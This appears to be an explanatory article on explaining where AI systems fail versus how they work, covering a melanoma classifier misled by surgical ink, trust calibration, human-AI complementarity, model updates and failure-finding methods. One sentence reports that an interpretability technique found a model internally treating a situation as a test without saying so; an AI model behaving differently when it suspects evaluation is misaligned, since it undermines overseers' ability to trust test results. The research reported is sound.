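# Explaining where AI systems fail: does it improve trust, reliance and protection from harm more than explaining how they work?

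## How does explaining where an AI system fails differ from explaining how it works?

Explainable AI is a branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them. It began in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules and could display the rules behind a given answer. Interest surged again in the late 2010s. By then the most accurate systems were neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, and people couldn't understand these systems by reading the numbers. Doctors, bank staff and job counsellors were also starting to get predictions from such systems, and had to decide case by case whether to follow them.

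*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers use "explainable AI" in a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense covers information that reveals how a model reaches its decisions, while the broad sense also includes background facts such as the data the model learned from and how well it performs. Most of the field's methods provide explanations in the narrow sense. But a user can also learn where the system tends to go wrong, which is quite different from knowing how it reaches its decisions.

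### A skin-cancer classifier and a surgeon's pen

Surgeons often mark the skin with violet-blue ink before they cut. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports how this ink affects a neural network that recognises melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. The network had learned from more than 120,000 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin) and had European approval as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without the ink.

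Without ink in the photographs, the network correctly identified 84.1% of the harmless moles as harmless and raised 17 false alarms. With ink, it identified only 45.8% correctly and raised 58 false alarms. When the researchers cropped the inked photographs to show only the lesion, the false alarms fell to 3.

Suppose a dermatologist gets the result "probably melanoma" for a mole that a colleague has already marked in ink. A heat map could help her by colouring the areas of the photograph that most influenced the score. The researchers made such maps, which linked the false alarms to the blue markings. A written warning could also help her: "This system often mistakes inked moles for melanomas, so crop out the ink or photograph the skin before marking it." She can learn from the warning that this result is suspect and what to do about it, whereas the map shows only what influenced the score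 and leaves her to work out the rest.

The comparison flatters the sentence a little, since somebody had to discover the problem before anyone could write it down.

### Explanations of internals

An explanation of internals describes how a model computes its output. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, uses the term "mechanismal explanations" for roughly the same category, which includes facts about a model's structure and training data.

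The simplest example is a list of feature weights, where a feature is one of the inputs a model takes into account. Austria's public employment service had an algorithm that scored job-seekers on a short list of features, including gender, age group, citizenship, education and work history. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) used it as a test case to ask laypeople what they would want to know about such systems. Feature weights would show a job-seeker how much each item, such as her age, had counted for or against her. When a model is too complex to have readable weights, methods such as LIME estimate them from outside the model. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

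A saliency map does something similar for pictures, and the melanoma heat maps are a basic version. For each pixel, the method calculates how much the melanoma score would change if that pixel changed slightly. It then colours in the pixels with the largest effect.

Researchers also study a language model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers try to work out what they represent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into English. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the rebuilding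 fails if the description leaves out too much. The training doesn't directly reward faithful or readable descriptions, so the researchers also checked their findings by other methods. In a check of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the technique found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test although its written output gave no hint of it.

Sarkar argues that when someone asks a chatbot to explain its answer, the chatbot generates the explanation through the same word-by-word prediction as the answer, with no built-in connection to the computation that produced the answer. In a well-known example, New York lawyers filed a brief with invented court cases after trying to check them by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real. Such a self-explanation may still be useful as an argument to consider, but without independent evidence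 it doesn't count as an explanation of how the chatbot produced its answer.

### Limitation explanations

A limitation explanation is information about where, when or why a system is likely to be wrong, whatever the source of that information. It helps to separate five kinds, each illustrated here with an example from skin-lesion systems. Several of the figures below come from *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025), a review that combined 18 studies with more than 70,000 test images. Some are AUROC values. The AUROC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen cancerous lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

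1. An overall error rate states how often the system is wrong. Pooling the six studies with complete counts, Tjiu and Lu estimate that the systems catch 91% of cancers and correctly clear 64% of harmless lesions. The second figure is shaky (the plausible range runs from 47% to 78%), and neither helps a doctor to decide which results to doubt.
2. A failure pattern describes a recognisable group of cases on which the system errs unusually often. Inked moles are one such group. Patients with darker skin are another: the pooled AUROC was 0.82 for them and 0.89 for patients with lighter skin.
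3. A warning about a single case concerns the output now on the screen. It may be a confidence score, a number for how likely this one output is to be correct, or it may be a notice that the photograph contains ink.
4. An account of why the system errs gives a cause. The melanoma researchers suspect that ink appeared mostly in the training images of melanomas, so that the network came to associate the two. If they're right, a doctor might also be wary of other traces that clinicians leave on suspicious skin, even where nobody has tested them.
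5. A mismatch between design and use, which some designers call a seam, arises when the conditions of use differ from what the developers assumed. The pooled AUROC was 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 for smartphone images. Different studies stand behind each figure, so this isn't one product getting worse as it leaves the clinic, but a buyer should still hesitate to assume that specialist results will carry over to a phone.

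These kinds of explanation overlap in practice. A single on-screen message can include a flag that a photograph is inked, a warning that inked photographs cause false alarms, and the suspected reason for those false alarms.

### Do users ask for both?

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, studied explanation through the questions people ask AI systems. They reviewed existing explanation methods and listed the questions each could answer, then added questions about a model's data, output and performance. Using this list, they interviewed 20 designers and related staff at IBM about what their products' users wanted to know, and extended the list from the answers.

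The resulting question bank has nine main categories, with separate ones for how a system works and where it fails. The "How" category includes questions such as "How does the system make predictions?" and "What features does the system consider?" The "Performance" category includes "How often does the system make mistakes?" and "In what situations is the system likely to be correct/incorrect?"

The two kinds of explanation also require different information. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) matches each category of question to techniques that can answer it. For "how" and "why" questions, it lists feature weights and methods such as LIME. For questions about performance, it lists accuracy figures, uncertainty estimates and written descriptions of a model's strengths and limits. *TalkToModel* (2022) describes a program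 that lets people question a model in ordinary language. When a user asks in which situations the model is likely to be incorrect, the program summarizes the model's common mistakes on test data. This requires a set of cases with known answers, but no access to the model's internals.

However, the designers interviewed in 2020 repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom of their users' needs, and often put "why did it give this result?" at the top. The low ranking seems to reflect doubts about bare numbers more than about explaining failure patterns. Their complaints were mostly about accuracy percentages and confidence scores, which they thought lay users would struggle to interpret or act on. They sounded keener when they talked about specific weaknesses. One, who worked on a medical imaging product, wanted to be able to tell users "we know this fails in this way". Another mentioned that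 users of a sales inventory tool would want to concentrate on the items where the prediction was likely to be wrong. The ranking also comes from designers at a single company speaking for their users.

People may also ask how a system works in order to learn where it fails. In the 2021 study, a health professional was asked what she would want to know about a tool for predicting medical emergencies. She wondered which algorithm it used and why the developers had chosen it. She wanted to know what such a method might miss so that, when a prediction clashed with her clinical experience, she could judge whether to rely on that experience. Sarkar argues more generally that people mostly need an explanation to help them decide whether the output is correct and what to do if it isn't.

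### Two hard cases

The melanoma heat maps concern the network's internals, and they helped to expose a failure, but a single map doesn't explain where the network fails. A dermatologist who sees the colour sitting on the ink learns that the ink affected the score, but not whether the verdict is wrong. The network also flagged all 23 real melanomas with ink in the picture, so a score that depends partly on ink can still lead to the right answer. The researchers could treat the maps as evidence of a fault because they had photographs of the same lesions without ink and knew the diagnoses. Once they had combined this evidence and reported that ink causes false alarms, their readers had a limitation explanation they could use without seeing a map.

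A reliability score computed from internal activity poses the opposite puzzle. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded language models' activations after the models had processed a question but before they produced any of the answer. They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether the answer would be correct. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions. They predicted correctness better than methods without access to the internals, and better than the models' own stated confidence.

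A chatbot might show such a score next to an answer, such as "30% likely to be correct." The score comes from deep inside the network, but for the user it is a warning to check that one answer, and she learns nothing from it about how the network works.

It is less clear how much the internals contribute to such scores. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with simpler signals, such as answer length and question difficulty. Early in a model's reasoning, the internal activity adds little to predictions across different questions once question difficulty is taken into account, though it still helps to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Part of what a probe detects may therefore be that the question is hard. This matters to an engineer, because a simpler method might then do nearly as well, but the user would get much the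 same warning either way.

So the distinction depends on what the user learns, regardless of whether the information came from inside the model or from a count of its mistakes. An explanation of why a system errs can include a good deal about how it works, but it still counts as a limitation explanation as long as the user learns something about the errors.

### Trust, reliance and why more trust is no success in itself

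Both kinds of explanation are usually meant to help people trust a system more appropriately. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system, whereas reliance is the behaviour of actually following its output. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated machines, argue for keeping the two separate because trust is not the only thing that affects behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot but not use it, either because she has no time to switch it on or because she is confident in her own skill and prefers to steer.

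Trustworthiness, by contrast, is how capable the system is of doing what the person needs. Trust is calibrated when it matches that capability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds it overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted its automated navigation and failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automatic controllers and rejected them, even though the controllers could have helped.

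For a single piece of advice there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Lee and See use the older words misuse and disuse for roughly what this table lists as overreliance and underreliance.

More trust generally moves people from the right-hand column to the left, which helps in the top row and does harm in the bottom row. A doctor who always followed the melanoma network would be wrong on 18 of the 130 lesions when there was no ink, and on 58 of them when there was. If an explanation made her trust the network more on every lesion, she would probably do fine on clean skin but accept many more false alarms on inked skin.

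She needs trust that varies with the case. Lee and See call this specificity: a person trusts particular functions in particular situations, not the machine as a whole. The ink results show how specific that trust may need to be. Of the network's 39 alarms on clean skin, 22 were real melanomas, compared with only 23 of its 81 alarms on inked skin. But all 49 of its all-clears on inked skin were correct. These shares hold for this set of lesions, which contained far more melanomas than a doctor would meet among everyday moles. Distrusting the network whenever there is ink would be too crude, since a doctor who dismissed every inked alarm would miss all 23 melanomas. An overall error rate can bring her average trust to about the right level, but it can't tie that trust to particular cases. A failure pattern or a warning about a single case could.

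Explaining how a system works might also help a user learn where it fails. Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base their trust: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it operates), and purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it accordingly). Explanations of limitations mostly concern performance, though mismatches between design and use fall under purpose. Explanations of internals concern process. Lee and See also hold that people draw inferences from one kind of information to another, so someone who understands the process can estimate the performance. This is probably the best argument for explaining internals to a user who cares only about errors, because in principle she could then foresee failures that nobody has recorded yet. But the argument holds only if she can make that inference, often in the middle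 of a working day.

Liao, Gruen and Miller observe that product teams tend to worry about users trusting their systems too little, and look to explanations to improve adoption. More trust helps adoption whether or not the system deserves it, so companies have a reason to prefer explanations that simply raise trust. To find out whether an explanation has helped the user, a study that measures trust also has to record when the system was right and what people did when it was wrong.

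## When can knowing a system's weak spots improve a decision?

A person and an AI system can be right more often together than either would be alone, provided that they are good at different cases. Researchers call this complementarity, and Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out when it can happen. They sort cases into kinds, so that the system has the same chance of error on every case of one kind, and so does the person. Team accuracy is highest if each case goes to whichever of the two does better on that kind:

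best team accuracy = Σ pᵢ × max(sᵢ, hᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of cases that belong to kind i, sᵢ is the system's accuracy on them, and hᵢ is the person's. (Donahue and colleagues use error rates and take the lower one, which comes to the same thing.)

The formula applies to a person who either follows the system or overrides it. A person and a system working as a team can occasionally do better. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that they can exchange information and reach an answer that neither started with.

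### A worked example

Suppose a system is 92% accurate on the 70% of cases that are common and 52% accurate on the other 30%, its weak spot. The person using it is 75% accurate on both. These numbers are invented, but the overall accuracies, 80% for the system and 75% for the person, are realistic. In an income-guessing experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), the AI was right 80% of the time and people working alone were right 78% of the time.

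| | Common cases (70%) | Weak spot (30%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 92% | 52% | 80% |
| Person alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Person overrides only in the weak spot | 92% | 75% | 86.9% |

A person who always follows the system is right 80% of the time. If she overrides it only in its weak spot, she is right 86.9% of the time, although neither she nor the system has become better at the task.

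That figure requires her to sort every case correctly. Suppose instead that she recognises which kind of case she has with probability q. When she mistakes a common case for a weak one, she falls back on her own 75%, and when she mistakes a weak case for a common one, she accepts the system's 52%. Her accuracy is then

0.7 × [0.92q + 0.75(1 − q)] + 0.3 × [0.75q + 0.52(1 − q)] = 0.681 + 0.188q

At q = 0.7 this gives 81.3%, so most of the gain is gone. Below the break-even point, near q = 0.63, she would do better to always follow the system. If she sorted by tossing a coin, she would get 77.5%, halfway between the system's accuracy and her own.

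By the same equation, an explanation that raises q by ten percentage points would raise team accuracy by only 1.9 points, which a small experiment could easily miss.

Too much caution can do more harm than too little, because common cases outnumber weak ones. If she spots every weak case, she can wrongly override the system on up to 58% of the common cases before she loses all the benefit. If she spots only half of the weak cases, that limit drops to 29%. A vague warning that makes her suspicious of everything could therefore leave her worse off than no warning.

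Donahue and colleagues also prove that whenever the team is more accurate than both the person and the system alone, at least one kind of case gains nothing from the system. In the example, the team's accuracy on cases in the weak spot is at most 75%, which the person achieved alone, and at q = 0.7 it is only 68%. A clinic could report that its diagnoses had improved overall even though they had become worse for patients in the weak spot. This would be especially troubling if those patients were, say, the ones with darker skin.

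### Five conditions

Knowing a system's weak spots can improve a decision only if its errors cluster in certain kinds of cases, the user can recognise those cases and has a better alternative for them, she acts on what she knows, and the description she relies on stays accurate.

If the system were 80% accurate on every kind of case, it would have no weak spot, and she would do best to always follow it. In the example, 72% of the system's errors fall in 30% of the cases. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) calls a pattern's share of all errors its "coverage". Knowing where errors cluster helps her improve on the system only if she is more accurate than it is on those cases. A system with 82% accuracy on the common cases and just over 75% on the rest would also average 80% and have a weak spot, but a person with 75% accuracy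 couldn't improve on it anywhere. Donahue and colleagues prove that no gain is possible when one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. As systems get better, there are fewer places where knowing their weak spots helps in this way.

Users have to recognise the cluster when they make the decision, from things they can see. A dermatologist can easily see ink on a mole, but a description like "cases unlike the training data" could be accurate and still be useless to a dermatologist who has never seen that data. Even plain descriptions can mislead. Stringham and colleagues found signs that people applied some of them to questions they didn't fit. People also may not be looking for clusters. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that users tend to form one overall expectation of an AI and carry it from task to task. For example,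 someone who has seen a chatbot write fluent text may expect it to be just as good at planning a trip.

Sorting cases helps only if the person in the example beats the system's 52% accuracy on the weak cases, whatever her average skill. If she were only 50% accurate on them, perfect sorting would give 79.4% overall, slightly worse than following the system everywhere. The weak cases can be hard for her too, as blurry images are for both people and machines. Donahue and colleagues construct an example where both the person and the system do worse on the same kind of case, and the team is still more accurate than either alone.

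Besides using her own judgement, she could ask a colleague, order another test or, with the inked moles, crop the photograph and run the system again. Users of language models often have fewer options, and Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help someone who knows she shouldn't use the model for a problem but can't solve it herself.

She also has to act on the knowledge. If she recognises every weak case but overrides the system on only half of them, perhaps because she is in a hurry or would have to justify each override, she gets half the gain.

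Donahue and colleagues illustrate partial reliance with doctors who use an algorithm to help grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Alone, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. In one scenario, the doctors give three-quarters of the weight to whichever judgement is better for the kind of record they are grading. Their combined grades are still off by 0.53 on average, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. Always choosing the better judgement would reduce the error to about 0.43. When the doctors instead give nine-tenths of the weight to the worse judgement, the error rises to 0.79, worse than either the doctors or the algorithm alone.

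### Simple and consistent errors are easier to learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how hard it is for people to recognise a cluster of errors. They call the line between the cases an AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong its error boundary. They expected people to learn this boundary more easily if it was simple, meaning a short description covers the errors, and consistent, meaning the system always fails on the cases described and never on others. They also expected people to struggle more when each case had more features to keep track of.

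Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 25 workers in each condition. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a "compute" button that supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers chose at random which objects counted as defective, so workers could learn when Marvin tended to fail but couldn't become experts at the task.

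On average the workers did learn, but sometimes indirectly. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker started overriding Marvin on those but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. After several more losses the worker began overriding it on the blue ones too, then made a mistake on a red one, and only after that overrode Marvin on all small circles. Most of this worker's mistakes came before round 45.

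Workers scored higher when the pattern of errors was simple, with one combination of features covering all the errors (say, red squares) rather than two (red squares and small circles). Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose. For a given number of features, though, workers did better when the description of the errors was more specific.

Consistency seems to have mattered even more. Bansal and colleagues first made Marvin fail on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the description and on none of the others. Workers found this harder, but the share who made the best choice still eventually rose to 100%. Then they made Marvin fail on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't. Workers barely improved, and the share who made the best choice stayed near 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting Marvin's verdict on an object outside the description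 was still the right policy, but it earned 1 cent on average instead of 4, with a large loss about one time in seven.

Real systems probably resemble that last condition most. The system in the worked example is even noisier, erring on 48% of the cases in its weak spot and 8% of the others. A user might work with it for months without discovering the pattern, which is a good reason to tell her about it. But the workers in this experiment had to find the pattern themselves, so the results can't show how well telling people works. Bansal and colleagues mention explaining the error boundary as a promising direction.

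Workers in the game also had advantages that most workplaces don't offer. The compute button guaranteed a better alternative, and workers found out after every round whether they had chosen well, whereas a doctor may wait months for a biopsy result or never hear what happened to the patient. The researchers also dropped the workers who scored in the bottom quarter, to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look somewhat easier than it was.

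Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should consider more than accuracy when choosing between models. They suggest that a slightly less accurate model could be the better choice if people can more easily learn where it fails.

### When an update moves the weak spots

A user's knowledge of a system can also go out of date. In the worked example, if an update raised the system's accuracy in the weak spot from 52% to 85% and changed nothing else, the system alone would score 89.9%. A user who kept overriding it there would still score 86.9%, so a warning that used to help her would now make her rely on the system too little.

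The problem is worse when an update creates new errors. Suppose accuracy rises to 95% in the old weak spot but falls from 92% to 80% on the common cases. The system's overall accuracy rises from 80% to 84.5%. But if the user still follows it on the common cases and overrides it on the others, her accuracy falls from 86.9% to 78.5%. She would have done better with the old version, or without knowing about its weak spots.

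In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues address this second problem. They call an update compatible to the extent that the new version still gets right what the old one got right. Using data from three high-stakes fields, they found that standard training methods don't produce compatible updates. They propose penalising new errors during retraining, with a penalty that developers can adjust to trade some accuracy for compatibility. The group's related experiments, summarised in *Beyond Accuracy*, showed that a more accurate but incompatible update can reduce the team's performance.

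In 2019 this mainly concerned classifiers that an organisation retrained occasionally. Developers of language models now release new versions much faster. Google released versions 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 of its Gemini Flash model within three and a half months, between May and September 2026. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested how such updates affect a model's grading of how relevant a passage is to a search query. They kept the instructions fixed, changed only the model version, and counted the grades that went from right to wrong.

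The loss was 28.0% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini and 22.6% when Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, but only 2.3% when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash. (The paper's accuracy figures imply that these are shares of all grades, in which case GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini had got right.) With a different, more structured set of instructions, the loss for GPT-5 Mini fell to 11.5%, so what an update breaks depends partly on how the user works with the model. At least individually, small, frequent updates may therefore be less disruptive than rare, large ones.

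Users cannot always predict where an updated model will make new errors from where the old version had low confidence. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates to small open models released between late 2023 and early 2025. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points but also introduced errors on questions that the old version had answered correctly. On one set of multiple-choice questions, these new errors tended to occur where the old version had low confidence (AUROC 0.74 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance). On a set of programming problems, the old version's confidence predicted new errors little better than chance (0.44 to 0.64). None of the other signals they tried worked across all tasks and updates.

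Both studies count individual answers, and a failure pattern can persist even when many of those answers change. If 2% of answers flip roughly at random, "it often fails on inked moles" remains true. But some evidence suggests that the patterns change too. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five types for GPT-3.5-turbo and only one for the newer GPT-4o. Users of the newer model who followed a guide to the older one's weak spots would have avoided many problems that the newer model could solve.

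Users may not know that a system has been updated. *What Lies Beneath* (2025) observes that updates often come with little or no notice, and that exhaustive testing becomes impractical as AI systems spread into specialised work. Users may not become more cautious when the system's explanations change, either. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) found that when explanations changed with an update, people followed the AI's recommendations about as often as before, although their stated trust in it could shift.

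A description of a system's weak spots needs a version number, and someone has to recheck it after each update. How long it stays accurate probably depends on what causes the errors. If a network fails on moles marked with ink because of its training images, better images could fix the problem in the next release. But a hospital system that predicts readmissions may have no record of whether patients take their medication. Until someone adds that information, the system will continue to make errors about patients who don't, even if the developer improves the model.

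## How are a system's failure patterns found and described?

Developers usually produce a warning like the one about inked moles in four steps. They run the system on cases with known answers, sort its errors into groups, describe each group in words, and check the descriptions on new cases. The test cases should be ones the system didn't learn from, or it will look more accurate than it is.

### Which groups deserve a warning?

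To decide whether a group of cases is worth telling users about, Stringham and colleagues combine coverage, the group's share of all errors, with a second measure:

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Coverage measures how much of the problem a warning would address, and the error ratio measures how often the warning would be justified. An error ratio of 0.5 means one answer in three is wrong, and 0.33 means one in four.

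The melanoma experiment gives a small example if its 130 clean photographs and 130 inked ones go into a single pool.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 76 | 184 | 100% | 0.41 |
| Clean photographs | 18 | 112 | 24% | 0.16 |
| Inked photographs | 58 | 72 | 76% | 0.81 |
| Inked photographs that the network calls melanoma | 58 | 23 | 76% | 2.52 |

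Narrowing the group from all inked photographs to those the network classifies as melanoma triples the error ratio. The narrower group still includes every error on inked skin, because all of those errors were false alarms. A dermatologist can also apply the narrower description, since she sees both the ink and the network's classification. She couldn't apply "inked moles that are harmless", because she doesn't yet know whether the mole is harmless.

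Descriptions can easily be too broad. Stringham and colleagues give the example of "complex problem solving", which might cover many of a model's errors but would also cover many of its right answers. They set their threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, and note that a hospital might want warnings at 0.33 or lower. A user who is right 75% of the time on her own, as in the earlier example, will be right more often if she overrides the system wherever its error ratio is above 0.33.

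### Grouping errors by labels that people wrote

The simplest way to form groups is to use labels that the test cases already have. Stringham and colleagues did this to find where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were weak in school mathematics, using a dataset whose creators had matched its 4,900 problems to 49 educational standards. Five standards passed the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, and they covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one passed for GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2% of the errors, so someone who never used GPT-4o for that type of problem would still be exposed to almost nine-tenths of its errors.

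They also grouped GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, by subject. Two health subjects passed the threshold and covered 36.7% of the health errors. In mathematics every subject passed it, so the only possible warning was "don't use it for maths", which is easy to remember but doesn't help people judge which maths questions the model is more likely to get wrong.

Experts or a language model can also label the errors afterwards. In *SAHM* (2026), a test of Arabic financial reasoning, two annotators with financial backgrounds reviewed GPT-5's accounting errors. They attributed 39% to applying the wrong principle, 31% to confusing two related concepts and 20% to arithmetic. *HyperLogic* (2026) used a language model to sort wrong answers to logic puzzles into nine categories. Missing a valid possibility or adding an invalid one accounted for 50% to 64% of each model's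 errors, including GPT-5.6 Sol's.

These percentages resemble coverage but have no matching error ratio, because a right answer can't belong to a category like "confused two concepts". The categories describe how a model fails, which may help a developer fix it, but a user looking at a new question can't tell whether the model is about to confuse two concepts. *HyperLogic* also reports that most of the models made more errors as the number of possibilities in a puzzle grew, which a user might be able to use.

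### Searching for groups that nobody labelled

The label needed to find a failure pattern is often missing. For example, some systems that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition. These systems often miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated yet and most need a diagnosis. Hospital records may not show which X-rays contain a drain, so developers can't simply count the errors with and without one.

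*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to motivate a method that searches for such groups automatically. The method first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar images get similar numbers. It uses embedding models trained on images paired with text, so a picture of a dog also gets numbers similar to those for the words "a photo of a dog". It then clusters the images by their embeddings, true labels and the system's predictions, which favours groups whose members look alike and share a type of error.

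Domino's last step chooses a description from a prepared list of phrases, so it can't produce the right phrase if it isn't on the list. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains that Domino takes the average embedding of the group, subtracts the average for the class that most of the group's members belong to, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. For a group of missed collapsed lungs, the subtraction removes what all collapsed lungs have in common and leaves what is distinctive about the missed ones.

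To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems with a known weak group, for instance by making one kind of image rare in the training data. Domino found the group in 36% of the problems, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and produced the group's exact name in 35%.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search inside the system itself. A neural network's last hidden layer, the one just before its output, tends to represent similar inputs by similar numbers. The Spotlight looks for a region of that layer where the average error is as high as possible. Each case i gets a weight that falls with its distance from the centre of the region:

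kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

Here xᵢ is the case's position in the layer, μ is the centre, and τ sets how narrow the region is. The method then adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ, where ℓᵢ measures how wrong the system was on case i. It also keeps Σkᵢ above a minimum size, because otherwise the region would shrink onto the single worst case. d'Eon and colleagues chose a minimum of 2% of the data for images and 5% for everything else, after finding that very small regions had no visible theme.

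The Spotlight picked out reviews written in Spanish when it was applied to a system that classified product reviews as positive or negative. The system had learned only from English and consistently called the Spanish reviews negative. When applied to a system that guessed gender from faces, the Spotlight picked out faces in profile. Nobody had labelled either group. Reading through the worst individual errors would have been much less useful. For the product reviews, almost all of these were cases where the customer's star rating contradicted the text, so the mistake was in the data.

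The Spotlight doesn't describe the regions it finds, so people have to look at the images in a region and say what they share, or count words to find which are unusually common in the texts.

### IntegrAI: looking for cases where people should act differently

Warning users about a group of cases where the system fails is of little use if they fail on those cases too. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents an algorithm, IntegrAI, that also takes account of what people do. It needs records of how people decide alone and of when they rely on the AI before receiving any training. It uses these records to look for regions of the data where people would have made better decisions by changing whether they used or ignored the AI's answer.

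Each region is a neighbourhood around a point in the embedding space, and it can depend on the AI's output as well as on the case. For example, a region could contain inked cases that the AI called melanoma. The developers limit how small or large a region may be, and can require that the same choice is right for most of its cases. In one test, each region had to contain 1% to 20% of the data, and the same choice had to be right for at least 80% of its cases.

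IntegrAI then has a language model describe the region from 15 random examples inside it and 5 outside it. Next, it looks for the case outside the region that best fits the description and the case inside that fits it worst. It adds these two counterexamples to the examples, prompts the model for a new description, and repeats.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of empty highways at night. The first description was "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather", which left out that the roads were empty, because the image captions mentioned cars only when cars were present. The algorithm then found a photograph from outside the region, showing a busy city street at night. After two rounds of revision, the description was about driving on "a clear and uncongested highway". In a separate test, using examples from outside the region changed the description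 of a set of pictures from "fruit" to "apple".

IntegrAI's search for regions was less impressive. When the task was to spot traffic lights in blurred road photographs, someone who followed ten of IntegrAI's rules exactly would have been wrong 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.9% for regions found by Domino. On three other datasets, a standard clustering method came within 0.6 percentage points of IntegrAI or did slightly better. The researchers also simulated people and AI systems with known strong and weak regions, and scored how well each method recovered those regions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. IntegrAI scored between 0.02 and 0.17, and the other methods between 0.01 and 0.11.

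### Asking a language model what the errors share

Developers can also skip the clustering and give a language model the list of errors. Stringham and colleagues compared two versions of this approach against IntegrAI. In the first, GPT-4o received only the questions a model had got wrong and described what they had in common. In the second, adapted from the D5 method, it also received the questions the model had got right and described how the two sets differed. They also tried a fourth method, Mapper, which builds a network of overlapping clusters, merges those with many errors, and uses GPT-4o to describe the result.

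The known patterns were the labelled groups that had passed the threshold. Another language model compared each one with every description a method had produced, rated the matches from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and kept the highest score. Its scores agreed closely with a human judge's. The researchers considered a description scoring 4 to be generally detailed enough to teach the pattern. In their view, one scoring 3 often omits something important and may mislead, and one scoring 2 is useless for teaching.

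| Method | School maths, GPT-4o (1 known pattern) | School maths, GPT-3.5-turbo (5) | Exam maths, GPT-3.5-turbo (5) | Exam health, GPT-3.5-turbo (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| Errors and right answers (D5) | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper | – | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

On school maths problems that three Claude 3 models got wrong, the errors-only prompt scored between 2.86 and 3.92, and IntegrAI stayed close to 3. Adding the model's written reasoning to the methods' input had mixed effects. Where it made the descriptions worse, they tended to shift from the mathematics involved to the number of steps in a problem.

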